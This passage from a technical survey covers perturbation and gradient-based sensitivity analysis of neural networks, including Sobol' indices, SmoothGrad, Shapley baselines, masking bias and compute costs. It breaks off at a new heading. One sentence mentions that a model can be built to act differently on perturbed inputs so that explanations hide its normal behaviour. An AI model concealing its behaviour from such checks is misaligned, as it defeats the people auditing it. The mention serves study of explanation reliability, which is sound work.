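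Text poses a different problem because words can't be changed by small amounts. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the analyst can differentiate an output with respect to those numbers. But a slightly shifted embedding usually matches no token, and deleting or replacing a word is a large change. Each token also has many derivatives, often thousands, which the analyst has to combine into one score. One option is to start Integrated Gradients from an embedding of zeros, a baseline Sundararajan and colleagues suggest for text, and add up the scores within each token.

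Refining the gradient made little difference in the film-review test by Fel and colleagues. On BERT, four gradient-based methods, including SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, scored between 0.682 and 0.689 for word deletion, much worse than leaving out one word at a time.

### SmoothGrad as a linear fit to random outputs

Under Gaussian noise, an analyst can compute the SmoothGrad map without derivatives. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that SmoothGrad's average gradient equals the coefficients of a linear model fitted to the network's outputs for the same noisy inputs. This linear fit is a version of LIME for continuous inputs, without LIME's distance weights or its penalty for complicated explanations.

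For a single input, let a be the noisy input, with mean x and variance σ², and let p(a) be its bell-shaped density. The proof has four steps:

1. The average derivative is the integral of f′(a)·p(a).
2. Integration by parts turns this into minus the integral of f(a)·p′(a). Nothing is left over at the ends because p falls to zero so quickly.
3. For a Gaussian density, p′(a) = −(a − x)·p(a)/σ². The average derivative is therefore E[(a − x)·f(a)]/σ², which is Cov(a, f(a))/σ².
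4. The slope of the best-fitting straight line is Cov(a, f(a))/Var(a), and Var(a) is σ², so the two are equal.

With several inputs and independent noise, the same argument applies to each input. The function x³ at x = 0, with σ = 1, is a simple check. Its derivative there is 0, but the average of its derivative over the noise, 3a², is 3. The covariance of a and a³ is the average of a⁴, which is also 3.

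Step 2 requires a function without jumps, such as a network built from continuous units. If a function jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, its derivative is 0 everywhere except at the threshold, so the average gradient is 0 even though the fitted line slopes upwards. The theorem also depends on Gaussian noise. If random masks hide inputs instead, the coefficients of a linear fit describe differences between shown and hidden inputs, and they need not match any average of local derivatives.

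Researchers disagree somewhat about what the averaging achieves. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) cites Seo and colleagues, who conclude that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient of the prediction function. But Agarwal and colleagues proved that with enough samples, the SmoothGrad map changes only gradually as the input changes. Its rate of change is limited by a multiple of the largest gradient divided by the noise level σ, so more noise makes the map steadier. This result seems decisive for large samples, though a steady map describes a blurred version of the function and can miss details that matter at the original input.

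The two routes can need very different numbers of samples. Let d be the number of inputs, G the largest possible length of the gradient, ε the error the analyst will accept and δ the acceptable probability of exceeding it. Agarwal and colleagues showed that a number of samples proportional to

(G/ε)² · ln(d/δ)

is enough for SmoothGrad. For the linear fit, with the noise, the input and ε fixed, their bound grows in proportion to

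d · ln(d/δ)

With δ = 0.05, going from 10 to 1,000 inputs multiplies the bound for gradients by 1.9 and the bound for outputs by 187. A linear function shows where the extra factor of d comes from. One backward pass gives all d coefficients exactly. Each forward pass gives only one number, so fitting the d coefficients and the constant takes at least d + 1 forward passes.

Both bounds give a sufficient number of samples, but fewer may be enough. They do not imply that gradients always need fewer samples, and the function x + 0.01·sin(1000x) is a counterexample. With σ = 0.01 and 50 noisy inputs, the average gradient has a standard error of about 1.0 because the individual derivatives vary widely, while the slope of a line fitted to the 50 outputs has a standard error of about 0.1.

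SmoothGrad and the linear fit both converged much faster than the bounds imply in experiments by Agarwal and colleagues. The experiments used small networks with two layers of ten units, on a simulated dataset with two inputs and on real data about company bankruptcies (15 inputs) and online shopping (11 inputs). About 100 samples were enough for the two kinds of explanation to agree closely. SmoothGrad converged faster than the linear fit, and both converged more slowly on a network with 86% accuracy than on one with 96%. Because the experiments used at most 15 inputs, they provide little evidence about images, where the factor of d would matter most.

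### Bounding a total index with derivatives

SmoothGrad keeps the signs of the derivatives, so effects that change direction cancel out. Around the origin, the derivative of y1 with respect to x2 is 2·x3, which averages to 0. SmoothGrad therefore gives x2 and x3 a score of 0 there, and so does the linear fit. Squaring the derivatives before averaging them prevents this. The derivative-based global sensitivity measure of input i is the mean squared derivative over the whole perturbation distribution:

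ν_i = E[(∂f/∂x_i)²]

This measure sets an upper limit on the total index, as Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2018), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, explain:

T_i ≤ C_i · ν_i / Var(y)

The constant C_i depends only on the distribution of x_i. It comes from the Poincaré inequality, which states that the variance of a function of one variable is at most C_i times its mean squared slope. A function can only vary a lot if it is steep somewhere. The bound follows in four steps, for independent inputs:

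1. Take all the terms in the decomposition of f that involve x_i. Their combined variance, divided by Var(y), is the total index.
2. Fix the other inputs. The terms now form a function of x_i alone that averages to 0, so the Poincaré inequality limits its mean square.
3. The remaining terms of f do not involve x_i, so the slope of this function is simply ∂f/∂x_i.
4. Average both sides over the other inputs and divide by Var(y).

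For a uniform input on an interval of length L, the constant is L²/π². On [−1, 1] this is 4/π², or about 0.405. The derivatives of y1 are 1, 2·x3 and 2·x2, with mean squares of 1, 4/3 and 4/3, and its variance is 7/9:

| Output and input | Mean squared derivative | Upper bound | True total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1, x1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| y1, x2 | 4/3 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| y1, x3 | 4/3 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
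| y2, x2 | 1 | 1.22 | 1 |

The bound for y2 is above 1, the highest value a total index can have. The bound is too high because the Poincaré inequality uses the largest variance possible for a given mean squared slope. On this interval, half a sine wave reaches that variance, and a straight line with the same mean squared slope has less.

A small bound is enough to dismiss an input, because the total index cannot exceed the bound. Roustant and colleagues suggest a threshold such as 5%. A large bound does not show that an input matters. In the function x1 + 0.01·sin(1000·x2), the input x2 has a total index of 0.00015, but its mean squared derivative is 50 and its bound is about 61. Ranking by mean squared derivative would also place x2 far above x1, even though x1 accounts for almost all of the variance. *Gradient-based Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for Global Sensitivity Analysis*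 (Lambert, Helbert and Lauvernet, 2025) accordingly describes derivative-based measures as suitable for screening inputs but not for ranking them.

A small bound can be misleading if the sampled points miss a region where the output changes steeply. Suppose an output is flat except for a steep rise from 0 to 1 that covers 0.01% of an input's range. About nine out of ten random samples of 1,000 points would miss the rise, so every sampled derivative would be 0 and the analyst would wrongly dismiss the input. Pick-freeze would easily detect the input's effect, because many pairs of runs lie on opposite sides of the rise.

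The bound also depends on the scale used for an input, but the total index does not. Roustant and colleagues give the example of x1 + x2, where both inputs have a standard normal distribution. The bound for each input is 1/2, which equals its total index. If the analyst first converts both inputs to a uniform scale from 0 to 1, the total indices stay the same but the bounds become infinite.

Some heavy-tailed distributions have no finite constant C_i. In *On One Dimensional Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024) address this by multiplying the squared derivative by a weight that depends on x_i before averaging. A good choice of weight also tightens the bound, as it did in their tests on a flood model. For uniform inputs on [−1, 1] with linear effects, the weight (1 − x_i²)/2 with a constant of 1 makes the bound exact. For x1 in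 y1, the average weight is 1/3, and dividing it by 7/9 gives the true index of 3/7. The same calculation for x2 gives 4/7.

The analyst can compute these measures without backpropagation by fitting a surrogate model to some forward runs and differentiating the surrogate. Lambert and colleagues use a Gaussian process, whose derivatives are also Gaussian processes with known uncertainty. They use that uncertainty to choose where to run the original model next. The resulting bound applies to the surrogate, which may be smoother than the network.

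### Counting passes for one output and for many

For one output and N sample points, computing the derivatives with respect to all d inputs takes N forward and N backward passes, regardless of d. Estimating Sobol' indices by pick-freeze takes N(d + 2) forward passes. With 643 inputs and 1,000 points, the derivatives take 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes, while the Sobol' indices take 645,000 forward passes.

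With k outputs the comparison changes, because each backward pass starts from a single output while a forward pass yields all of them. If the network has 100 outputs, the counts are:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared derivatives | 1,000 | 100,000 | Upper bounds on total indices |
| Pick-freeze | 645,000 | 0 | First-order and total indices |
| One shared random sample | 1,000 | 0 | First-order indices, HSIC or a linear fit |

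If a backward pass takes c times as long as a forward pass, derivatives of k outputs with respect to d inputs are faster than pick-freeze when c·k is less than d + 1. With c = 2 and 643 inputs, derivatives are faster for fewer than 322 outputs. For a classifier with 1,000 classes and a mask of 49 cells, pick-freeze is faster if the analyst wants a map for every class. For a language model's 200-token answer, one forward pass over the prompt and answer returns all 200 log-probabilities, but explaining each one separately with derivatives takes 200 backward passes.

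An analyst who needs only the sum of several outputs' derivatives can get it with one backward pass from the sum of those outputs, instead of one pass per output. Forward-mode differentiation computes the derivatives of all outputs with respect to one input in a single pass. It is faster than ordinary backpropagation when there are fewer inputs than outputs, but it would take 643,000 passes for the network in the table.

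The shared sample has by far the lowest count, but its 1,000 runs have to support 643 scores for each of the 100 outputs. Suppose the analyst scores each input by its squared correlation with an output, which is the share of the output's variance that a straight line explains. For an input with no effect, this score averages about 1/1,000 in a sample of 1,000. If all 643 inputs were irrelevant, their scores would still add up to about 0.64, and the largest single correlation would typically be about 0.1. The sample can therefore identify a few strong inputs, but not rank hundreds of weak ones. Scoring more outputs requires no extra runs, but it does not make any of the scores more accurate.

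In *Data-driven sensitivity analysis of complex machine learning models*, Tunkiel, Sui and Wiktorski (2020) studied a network that predicts the angle of an oil well at 100 depths from 643 measurements taken during drilling. They compared two black-box methods on a laptop. For Sobol' indices they used 5,000 points, which required 3,225,000 forward passes. Generating the inputs took 10 minutes, running the network took 38 minutes and calculating the indices took 40 minutes. They could use the same forward passes for all 100 outputs but had to repeat the index calculation for each one.

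Their own method started from 1,300 recorded samples and moved each input up and down by 10% of its range. The roughly 1.67 million forward passes took just over an hour, about three times as long per pass as the Sobol' runs. The published pseudocode runs the network on one altered sample at a time, which may explain the slower passes. Backpropagation would have given derivatives for the same samples with 130,000 backward passes, but those derivatives would describe the effect of changes much smaller than 10% of the range.

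The step-based scores have signs, so they showed that a steeper angle 5 metres before the start of the predicted stretch raises the nearby predictions and lowers the more distant ones. The map of Sobol' indices did not show these directions and looked noisier. Tunkiel and colleagues note that Sobol' indices commonly require 10,000 points for an uncertainty of 10%, twice as many as their computer's memory allowed.

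### Measured times for images

Fel and colleagues and Novello and colleagues both timed their methods on ResNet50. The times are averages in seconds for one map:

| Method | 2021, Tesla P100 | 2022, Quadro 8000 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.015 | – |
| Saliency | 0.031 | 0.360 |
| SmoothGrad | – | 0.063 |
| Integrated Gradients | – | 1.02 |
| HSIC, 764 passes | – | 0.96 |
| HSIC, 1,536 passes | – | 1.67 |
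| KernelSHAP | – | 4.10 |
| Sobol' | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| RISE | 13.2 | 8.4 |

In the 2021 test, the Sobol' method took about 425 times as long as Grad-CAM. It works without access to the network's internal values, but it was no better at locating objects. On photographs from the Pascal VOC collection, the highest-scoring pixel fell inside the box around the object 90.4% of the time for Grad-CAM, 89.6% for Sobol' and 86.4% for RISE. Sobol' and RISE both took about 1.6 milliseconds per forward pass, so nearly all of the difference in their running times comes from the number of passes.

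A gradient-based method can still be slow if it must compute many gradients in sequence. Extremal Perturbation, the slowest method in that test, uses gradients to search for the mask that best preserves the output. It took 26.5 seconds because each step of the search depends on the one before.

In a 2022 test, the faster version of HSIC was slightly quicker than Integrated Gradients, which Novello and colleagues present as evidence that black-box methods can compete with gradients on speed. The comparison depends on how many points Integrated Gradients uses, and the recommended number ranges from 20 to 300. The shortest times also look unreliable. Saliency took 0.360 seconds, almost six times as long as SmoothGrad, even though SmoothGrad averages several saliency maps. A related method that multiplies the saliency map by the image took only 0.023 seconds. Start-up time may explain these differences,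 and the gap of 0.07 seconds between HSIC and Integrated Gradients is too small to show which is faster.

The difference is much larger if the analyst wants maps for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Repeating Integrated Gradients for each class would take about 17 minutes at the measured speed. HSIC can reuse its 764 forward passes for every class and repeat only the arithmetic, which Novello and colleagues describe as negligible compared with the passes.

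Larger tasks take longer with any sampling method. For the object detector YOLOv4, HSIC took 34 seconds per image, compared with 155 for a version of RISE and 192 for KernelSHAP, each with 5,000 samples. Using fewer passes does not always reduce the time proportionally, because some methods, such as ProxySPEX, also have to fit decision trees.

### Memory, batching and remote access

A backward pass needs more memory than a forward pass because it uses values from every layer. In a forward pass alone, the computer can discard most of a layer's values once it has calculated the next layer. For a language model with 32 layers that represents each token by 4,096 two-byte numbers, storing one set of these numbers for a 10,000-token prompt takes 82 megabytes. Storing one set per layer takes 2.6 gigabytes, and the calculations inside each layer produce several more sets. The computer can save memory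 by storing only some of these values and recalculating the others during the backward pass, which adds up to about one forward pass of computation.

Sampling can also run into memory limits if the whole table of inputs is stored at once. The table that Tunkiel and colleagues used for their Sobol' indices had 3,225,000 rows and 643 columns, which takes 16.6 gigabytes at eight bytes per number, just over half of their laptop's 32 gigabytes. Generating the rows in smaller portions and keeping only the outputs avoids the problem.

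Graphics processors work fastest on batches of inputs, and random perturbations are easy to batch because no run depends on another. Fel and colleagues used batches of 64 images, so the 3,936 passes for one Sobol' map took 62 batches, and they report that larger batches would shorten the time further. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients can also process their points in batches, but backward passes need extra memory, which limits the batch size. Adaptive methods gain less from batching because they use earlier results to choose each run. Batching reduces the waiting time, but the total computation stays about the same.

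An analyst who can only reach a model through an application programming interface (API) usually cannot get its derivatives. For image models, the theorem by Agarwal and colleagues offers a partial substitute. The analyst can approximate the SmoothGrad map by sending noisy copies of an image and fitting a linear model to the returned scores. An unrestricted fit for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would need more than 150,000 copies, so in practice the analyst would have to add the same noise to whole blocks of pixels. This method does not work for a language model whose API accepts only text, because the analyst cannot add noise to the embeddings.

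Providers typically charge for each token, so the price rises with the number of forward passes. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, 5,000 masks that each keep half of the text add up to 25 million tokens. At one dollar per million tokens, one explanation would cost 25 dollars. If the API returns only generated text rather than the probability of a fixed answer, the analyst has to estimate that probability by generating many answers for each mask. For an answer with a probability of about one half, reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 100 generations per mask, or 500,000 for the whole explanation.

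## How the choice of perturbation changes the result

A sensitivity score depends on the perturbation distribution as well as the model. The ranking of a network's inputs can therefore change if the analyst draws the perturbed values from a different range, fills masked parts with a different value, or stops treating the inputs as independent. Each ranking can still be correct for the distribution used to compute it.

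### One function, two ranges

In the three-input example, y1 = x1 + 2·x2·x3. When all three inputs range over [−1, 1], x2 has a first-order index of 0 because its positive and negative effects cancel out. Now suppose x3 only ranges over [0.9, 1]. Its mean is 0.95 and its variance is 0.1²/12, or 0.00083. The function splits into

y1 = x1 + 1.9·x2 + 2·x2·(x3 − 0.95)

The three terms have variances of 1/3, 1.9²/3 = 1.2033 and 4 × 1/3 × 0.00083 = 0.0011, which add up to 1.5378. Dividing by this total gives the new indices:

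| Range of x3 and index for y1 | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1], first-order | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| [−1, 1], total | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| [0.9, 1], first-order | 0.217 | 0.783 | 0 |
| [0.9, 1], total | 0.217 | 0.783 | 0.0007 |

The first-order share of x2 rises from zero to 78%, while that of x3, which had tied for the largest, falls to almost zero. An analyst can safely ignore x3 within the narrow range, where fixing it at 0.95 changes y1 by at most 0.1, but not outside that range, because x2 has no effect when x3 is 0. The analyst should therefore choose a range that suits the question, for example the values an input takes in normal use or the values it could take if a sensor failed.

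### Baseline values

When the analyst uses masks, the perturbation distribution has two parts: how much of the input the masks hide, and what replaces the hidden parts. These are the common replacements:

| Replacement | What the network receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Pixels set to 0 | Parts that are already black do not change |
| Grey or the mean colour | A flat patch of medium brightness | The patch has artificial edges |
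| Blur | The region without fine detail | Colour and rough shape remain |
| Deletion | A shorter text | Later words move, and the grammar may break |
| Mask token or placeholder word | A text of the same length | The model may rarely have seen the token |
| Values resampled from data | Values from another real example | They may conflict with the parts that remain |

With resampling, estimating a mask's value accurately takes several forward passes instead of one, because that value is an average over many possible replacements.

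An input that already equals its baseline value always has a Shapley value of 0, however much the model relies on it. This matters for medical scans, which often contain black areas that match a baseline of zero. Sarpong and Commey consider that baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image.

The function y1 at the input (1, 1, 1) shows how far the scores can move. These are the exact Shapley values when the same baseline value replaces every masked input:

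| Baseline value | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

With a baseline of 0.5, x1 ranks last. With a baseline of −1, x1 is the only input with a nonzero score. Changing x2 from −1 to 1 lowers the output by 4 if x3 is still −1 and raises it by 4 if x3 is already 1, so the two effects cancel. Resampling each input from [−1, 1] gives the same scores as a baseline of 0.

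Real models show similar changes. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments by Sturmfels and colleagues in which changing the Integrated Gradients baseline from zero to the mean could reverse the sign of most inputs' attributions for the same model and input values.

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ only in how they represent a missing input. They used two types of model and five datasets about financial and health risks, and computed every version in the same way so that estimation error would not explain the differences. No version was best on every measure. The zero baseline had the best deletion score, 0.11 compared with 0.19 for the mean baseline, but the standard errors of 0.08 and 0.13 make that gap uncertain. Its rankings did not align with those of the versions that draw replacements from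 the data. In 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, none of the versions made decisions more accurate.

### An input that the model ignores

When inputs depend on each other, the analyst must also decide whether the resampled values should fit the values of the inputs that are kept. Interventional sampling, also called marginal sampling, draws the replaced inputs from the whole dataset regardless of the kept inputs. Conditional sampling draws them only from cases that match the kept inputs. If the inputs are independent, both methods give the same averages, as Vannucci notes for main effects.

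Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a model that reads x1 and ignores x2, so its output is simply x1. Both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x2 is always a copy of x1. At the input (1, 1), the average outputs are:

| Inputs kept | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 1 |
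| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. Interventional sampling keeps x2 = 1 and draws x1 from the whole dataset, so x1 is 0 half of the time. Conditional sampling draws x1 only from cases with x2 = 1, so x1 is always 1. The interventional Shapley values are therefore 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2, while the conditional values are 0.25 each. Interventional sampling gives no credit to x2, which the model ignores, but half of the runs that keep one input use the pairs (1, 0) or (0, 1), which never occur in the data.

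Janzing and colleagues explain that the conditional result is consistent with the dummy axiom, which gives a score of 0 to an input that has no effect on the value function. The conditional value function depends on whether x2 is kept, even though the model does not depend on x2, so x2 can have a nonzero score.

For a near-copy, Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, give formulas for the variance-based scores. The output is again x1, and both inputs have a standard normal distribution with correlation ρ. The first-order indices are 1 for x1 and ρ² for x2, and the total indices are 1 − ρ² and 0. With ρ = 0.95, the results are:

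| Score | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| First-order and total, inputs drawn independently | 1 | 0 |
| First-order, real joint distribution | 1 | 0.90 |
| Total, real joint distribution | 0.10 | 0 |
| Shapley effect, real joint distribution | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Under the real joint distribution, the total index of x1 is smaller than its first-order index, because little uncertainty about x1 remains once x2 is known. This cannot happen with independent inputs. As ρ approaches 1, the total indices of both inputs approach 0, so discarding every input with a small total index would remove the only input the model uses.

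### The case for interventional sampling

Janzing and colleagues defend interventional sampling with a causal argument. The quantities x1 and x2 may be inseparable in the world, but they are separate inputs to the model, so the analyst can set one without changing the other. The output then changes only if the model uses that input. The analyst needs no theory of how the quantities influence each other in the world. Interventional sampling also keeps the relationships among the replaced inputs, because the analyst can copy them all from one real record, and breaks only their relationship with the inputs that are not replaced.

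Lundberg and Lee defined their method with conditional averages and used interventional ones as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional averages are the right quantity. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) concludes that nobody should use conditional averages when inputs are correlated, because they turn correlations in the data into effects that do not exist in the model.

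### The case for conditional sampling

The main counterargument is that a model's output for an impossible input means little. Adults' medical records contain no one who is 190 centimetres tall and weighs 20 kilograms, so a network trained on them may give an arbitrary output for such a person. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly uses conditional averages, but acknowledges that they can give credit to an input the model does not use.

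*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) explains that crediting an unused input can help reveal other inputs that substitute for it. For example, a lender may remove a protected characteristic from its model while other inputs, such as the applicant's address, still carry the same information. The paper also finds serious problems with both kinds of sampling, because interventional sampling leaves the training distribution and conditional sampling requires a model of how the inputs are related.

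This extra model is hard to build because each subset of kept inputs has its own conditional distribution, and the data may not contain an exact match for several values at once. Sarpong and Commey list approximations that assume a multivariate normal distribution or use a trained generative model. Errors in these approximations carry over into the scores.

### Matching the sampling to the question

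In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether the analyst wants to explain a particular model or the process that produced the data. They tested both kinds of Shapley value on three problems.

In the first, a linear model predicted deaths within five years from health survey records of 25,535 people. It used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional score of 0. It had a nonzero conditional score, and including it in the analysis lowered the conditional scores of the inputs the model used. So conditional scores can change when the analyst adds a variable to the analysis, even if the model stays the same.

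In the second problem, a model of loan defaults, each applicant's inputs were ranked and set to their average values one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, but this test favours interventional scores almost by construction. In a linear model, for example, an input's interventional score is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly how much the prediction changes when that input is set to the mean. The result does show which ranking is useful for changing this model's output, provided that one input can be changed without affecting the others.

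For the third problem, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a linear model that tends to use only one gene from each correlated group. Conditional scores found more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did, because conditional scores divided the credit within each group. Another remedy was to fit a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, so that interventional scores also divided the credit.

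Chen and colleagues conclude that interventional sampling suits most explanations of models, and conditional sampling suits scientific discovery. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes the same division. Interventional sampling seems right for sensitivity maps because they describe the network, but only if the network gives meaningful outputs for the altered inputs.

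### Shapley effects as a compromise

Shapley effects divide the variance of the output among the inputs, even when the inputs are dependent. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, recommend them because they are never negative and still exist when some combinations of input values are impossible. Other versions of the variance decomposition for dependent inputs can give an input a negative share, and some do not exist for distributions with such gaps. Pick-freeze also has trouble with these gaps. If two inputs can only take the values (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), then x2 must be 0 whenever x1 is 1, so pick-freeze cannot vary x2 while holding x1 at 1.

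Owen and Prieur also prove that two inputs that determine each other have equal Shapley effects. Their example is the output 10⁶·x1 + x2, where x1 = 10⁶·x2. The first term is far larger, but they consider equal shares reasonable because either input alone determines the output.

With dependent inputs, a Shapley effect need not lie between the first-order and total indices. Iooss and Prieur show this for x1 + x2·x3, a function similar to y1, with standard normal inputs and a correlation between x1 and x3. At a correlation of 0.7, x3 has a first-order index of 0.245, a total index of 0.255 and a Shapley effect of 0.291. The Shapley effect combines a share of the interaction with x2 and a share of the variance that x3 explains through its correlation with x1.

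This compromise solves the problem of dividing the variance, but it does not settle the dispute about unused inputs. Shapley effects rely on conditional averages, so the ignored near-copy in the table above still receives 0.45. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* calls this a drawback for anyone who wants to find inputs that can be ignored, and proposes proportional marginal effects instead. Shapley effects weight every order of the inputs equally, while proportional marginal effects weight the orders according to how much explained variance is lost when inputs are removed. Removing x2 loses nothing, so x2 gets 0 and x1 gets 1. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) recommends calculating both, since an input with a clear Shapley effect but no proportional marginal effect probably matters only through its correlation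 with others.

If x1 and x2 are always equal, each explains the same variance in every combination, so neither measure, nor any other score based on that variance, can be used to identify which one the model uses. The analyst can only find out by running the network on inputs where x1 and x2 differ, which never occur in the data.

### How models respond to masked inputs

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a vision transformer that correctly classified a brain scan as "tumor". When they blacked out patches unrelated to the tumour, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, masking systematically shifted predictions towards "healthy", even when they avoided masking the central patches, where a tumour was most likely.

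They measure this missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on complete inputs:

bias = Σ_c q_c · ln(q_c / p_c)

Here p_c is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q_c is the same share for masked inputs. If the model labels half of the complete scans "tumor" but only 20% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.2·ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8·ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.19. Some of this bias may be legitimate, because "healthy" is a reasonable answer when the mask covers the tumor. The formula cannot separate this legitimate change from an error caused by the black patches themselves.

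The form of the bias determines how it affects a map. Suppose an image has 16 patches and masking lowers the log-odds of "tumor" by an amount that depends only on how many patches are hidden, reaching 4 when all are hidden. By symmetry, this raises each patch's Shapley value by 4/16 = 0.25. Irrelevant patches then appear to support the diagnosis, but the ranking of patches stays the same. The ranking changes if black patches affect the output more in some places than in others, or if the analyst explains probabilities instead of log-odds.

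A model can also be built to behave differently on perturbed inputs than on real ones, so that perturbation-based explanations hide its normal behavior.

### Retraining, recalibration and plausible replacements

One remedy is to train the network on masked inputs so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar. Sridhar and colleagues did this by masking each patch, word or table entry with probability 1/2. The remaining bias was 0.0007 for brain scans, between 0.02 and 0.03 for two other sets of medical images, and about 0.006 for three tabular datasets. It was still 0.17 and 0.15 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on two sets of medical exam questions. Retraining takes a lot of computation and requires access to the weights. It also produces a different network, so the resulting map describes the original only if the two work in the same way.

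MCal corrects a network's outputs without changing the network. For a model with m classes, it multiplies the class scores by an m by m matrix and adds a constant to each, so a two-class model needs only six numbers. The analyst chooses these numbers so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the complete input as closely as possible. Standard optimization can find the closest possible match. In the paper that introduced it, MCal worked better with a separate correction for each fraction of inputs masked. It often reduced the bias from masking more than retraining did, although retraining was better for brain scans. On the brain scans, MCal also improved LIME and SHAP explanations on a test of whether the top-ranked patches are enough to preserve the prediction.

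The method may overcorrect and remove part of the real effect of masking, because its target is the original prediction even when the mask hides the evidence for that prediction. It also needs the score of every class, which some interfaces do not provide.

Changing the architecture to skip missing parts is not always better. Sridhar and colleagues tested decision trees with built-in handling of missing values, and on two of the three tabular datasets the bias was larger than when missing values were replaced with averages.

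The analyst can instead fill the gap with plausible content, such as a background generated by an image model or a word predicted by a language model. This keeps the altered inputs closer to real ones, but each replacement takes at least one run of a second model, and Sarpong and Commey point out that someone must check that model too. Plausible replacements are a form of conditional sampling and have the same consequences. If the generative model is given an image with half of a dog hidden and fills in that half, the classifier's output hardly changes, so the hidden half looks unimportant.

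Retraining can also test sensitivity maps. Sarpong and Commey describe a procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain), in which the analyst masks the highest-scoring inputs throughout the dataset, trains a new network and checks whether its accuracy falls more than after masking the same number of inputs at random. This avoids testing a network on inputs unlike its training data, but it requires a complete training run for each number of inputs masked. The test can also reject a correct map. If the original network uses x1 but not its copy x2, masking x1 does not reduce the new network's accuracy, because that network can learn to use x2.

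### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that score inputs. Adapted to Monte Carlo sensitivity analysis, a report should state:

- the exact version of the model, and the output, such as a probability, its log-odds or the log-probability of a fixed answer
- the inputs studied, and how the analyst grouped pixels or words
- the range or distribution of each input, or the baseline value and the share of the input that the masks hide
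- whether the replacement values depend on the inputs that remain, and how the analyst modelled that dependence
- the estimator, the sampling design, the number of forward passes and the random seed
- confidence intervals, or the variation between repeated runs
- any processing of the map, such as taking absolute values, smoothing or cutting off the highest scores
- the tests of the map, including the replacement values used in those tests, and the known weaknesses of the method for this kind of data

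For the narrow-range example at the start of this section, one sentence would cover most of this: "We estimated first-order and total Sobol' indices of y1 = x1 + 2·x2·x3 for independent uniform inputs, with x1 and x2 on [−1, 1] and x3 on [0.9, 1], using Jansen's estimators with 1,000 random rows, 5,000 runs and seed 1."

These details also help when two maps of the same prediction disagree. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both maps explain the same output and group the inputs the same way, then comparing the baseline values and the type of sampling, and then measuring each map's sampling error against a run with a larger budget. The two methods really disagree about the model only if all of these match.

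## What sensitivity maps reveal about a model

If two runs differ only in x2 and give different outputs, they prove that the network uses x2 somewhere in the tested range. Showing that an output hardly depends on an input takes many more runs, and the result holds only for the chosen perturbation distribution. Neither result explains why the network responds as it does or shows whether the input matters in the real world.

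### Weak dependence and joint dependence

A small total index limits how often an input can change the output by a large amount. When the analyst redraws input i and keeps the others fixed, the squared change in the output averages 2·T_i·Var(y). The squared change can reach Var(y) in at most a fraction 2·T_i of runs, because a larger fraction would by itself push the average above 2·T_i·Var(y). For example, redrawing an input with a total index of 0.01 changes the output by a standard deviation or more in at most 2% of runs.

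Sometimes redrawing an input doesn't change the output in any sampled row. If the true probability of a change is p, N random rows all stay unchanged with probability (1 − p)^N, which is about 0.05 when p = 3/N. After 1,000 unchanged rows, the analyst can be 95% confident that changes occur in less than about 0.3% of cases. A test of this size would probably miss a phrase that alters a model's answer in one prompt out of 10,000.

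An input with a first-order index of 0 and a clearly positive total index, such as x2 for y1, affects the output only in combination with other inputs. This conclusion depends on both the scale of the output and the perturbation distribution. Suppose an answer contains two words, and each has a probability of 0.9 if its part of a picture is visible and 0.1 if it is hidden, regardless of the other part. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.81 with both parts visible, 0.09 with one and 0.01 with neither. The four-point difference is 0.81 − 0.09 − 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.64, which looks like a strong interaction, but the same difference calculated from the logarithms of these probabilities is 0.

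Kang and colleagues score generated answers on a logarithmic scale. In one test, a model described a photograph as "A dog playing with a basketball", and the patches showing the dog and the ball together raised the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model understands how the dog and the ball are related. The result supports the narrower conclusion that this answer becomes much more likely when both are visible.

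### Internal computation

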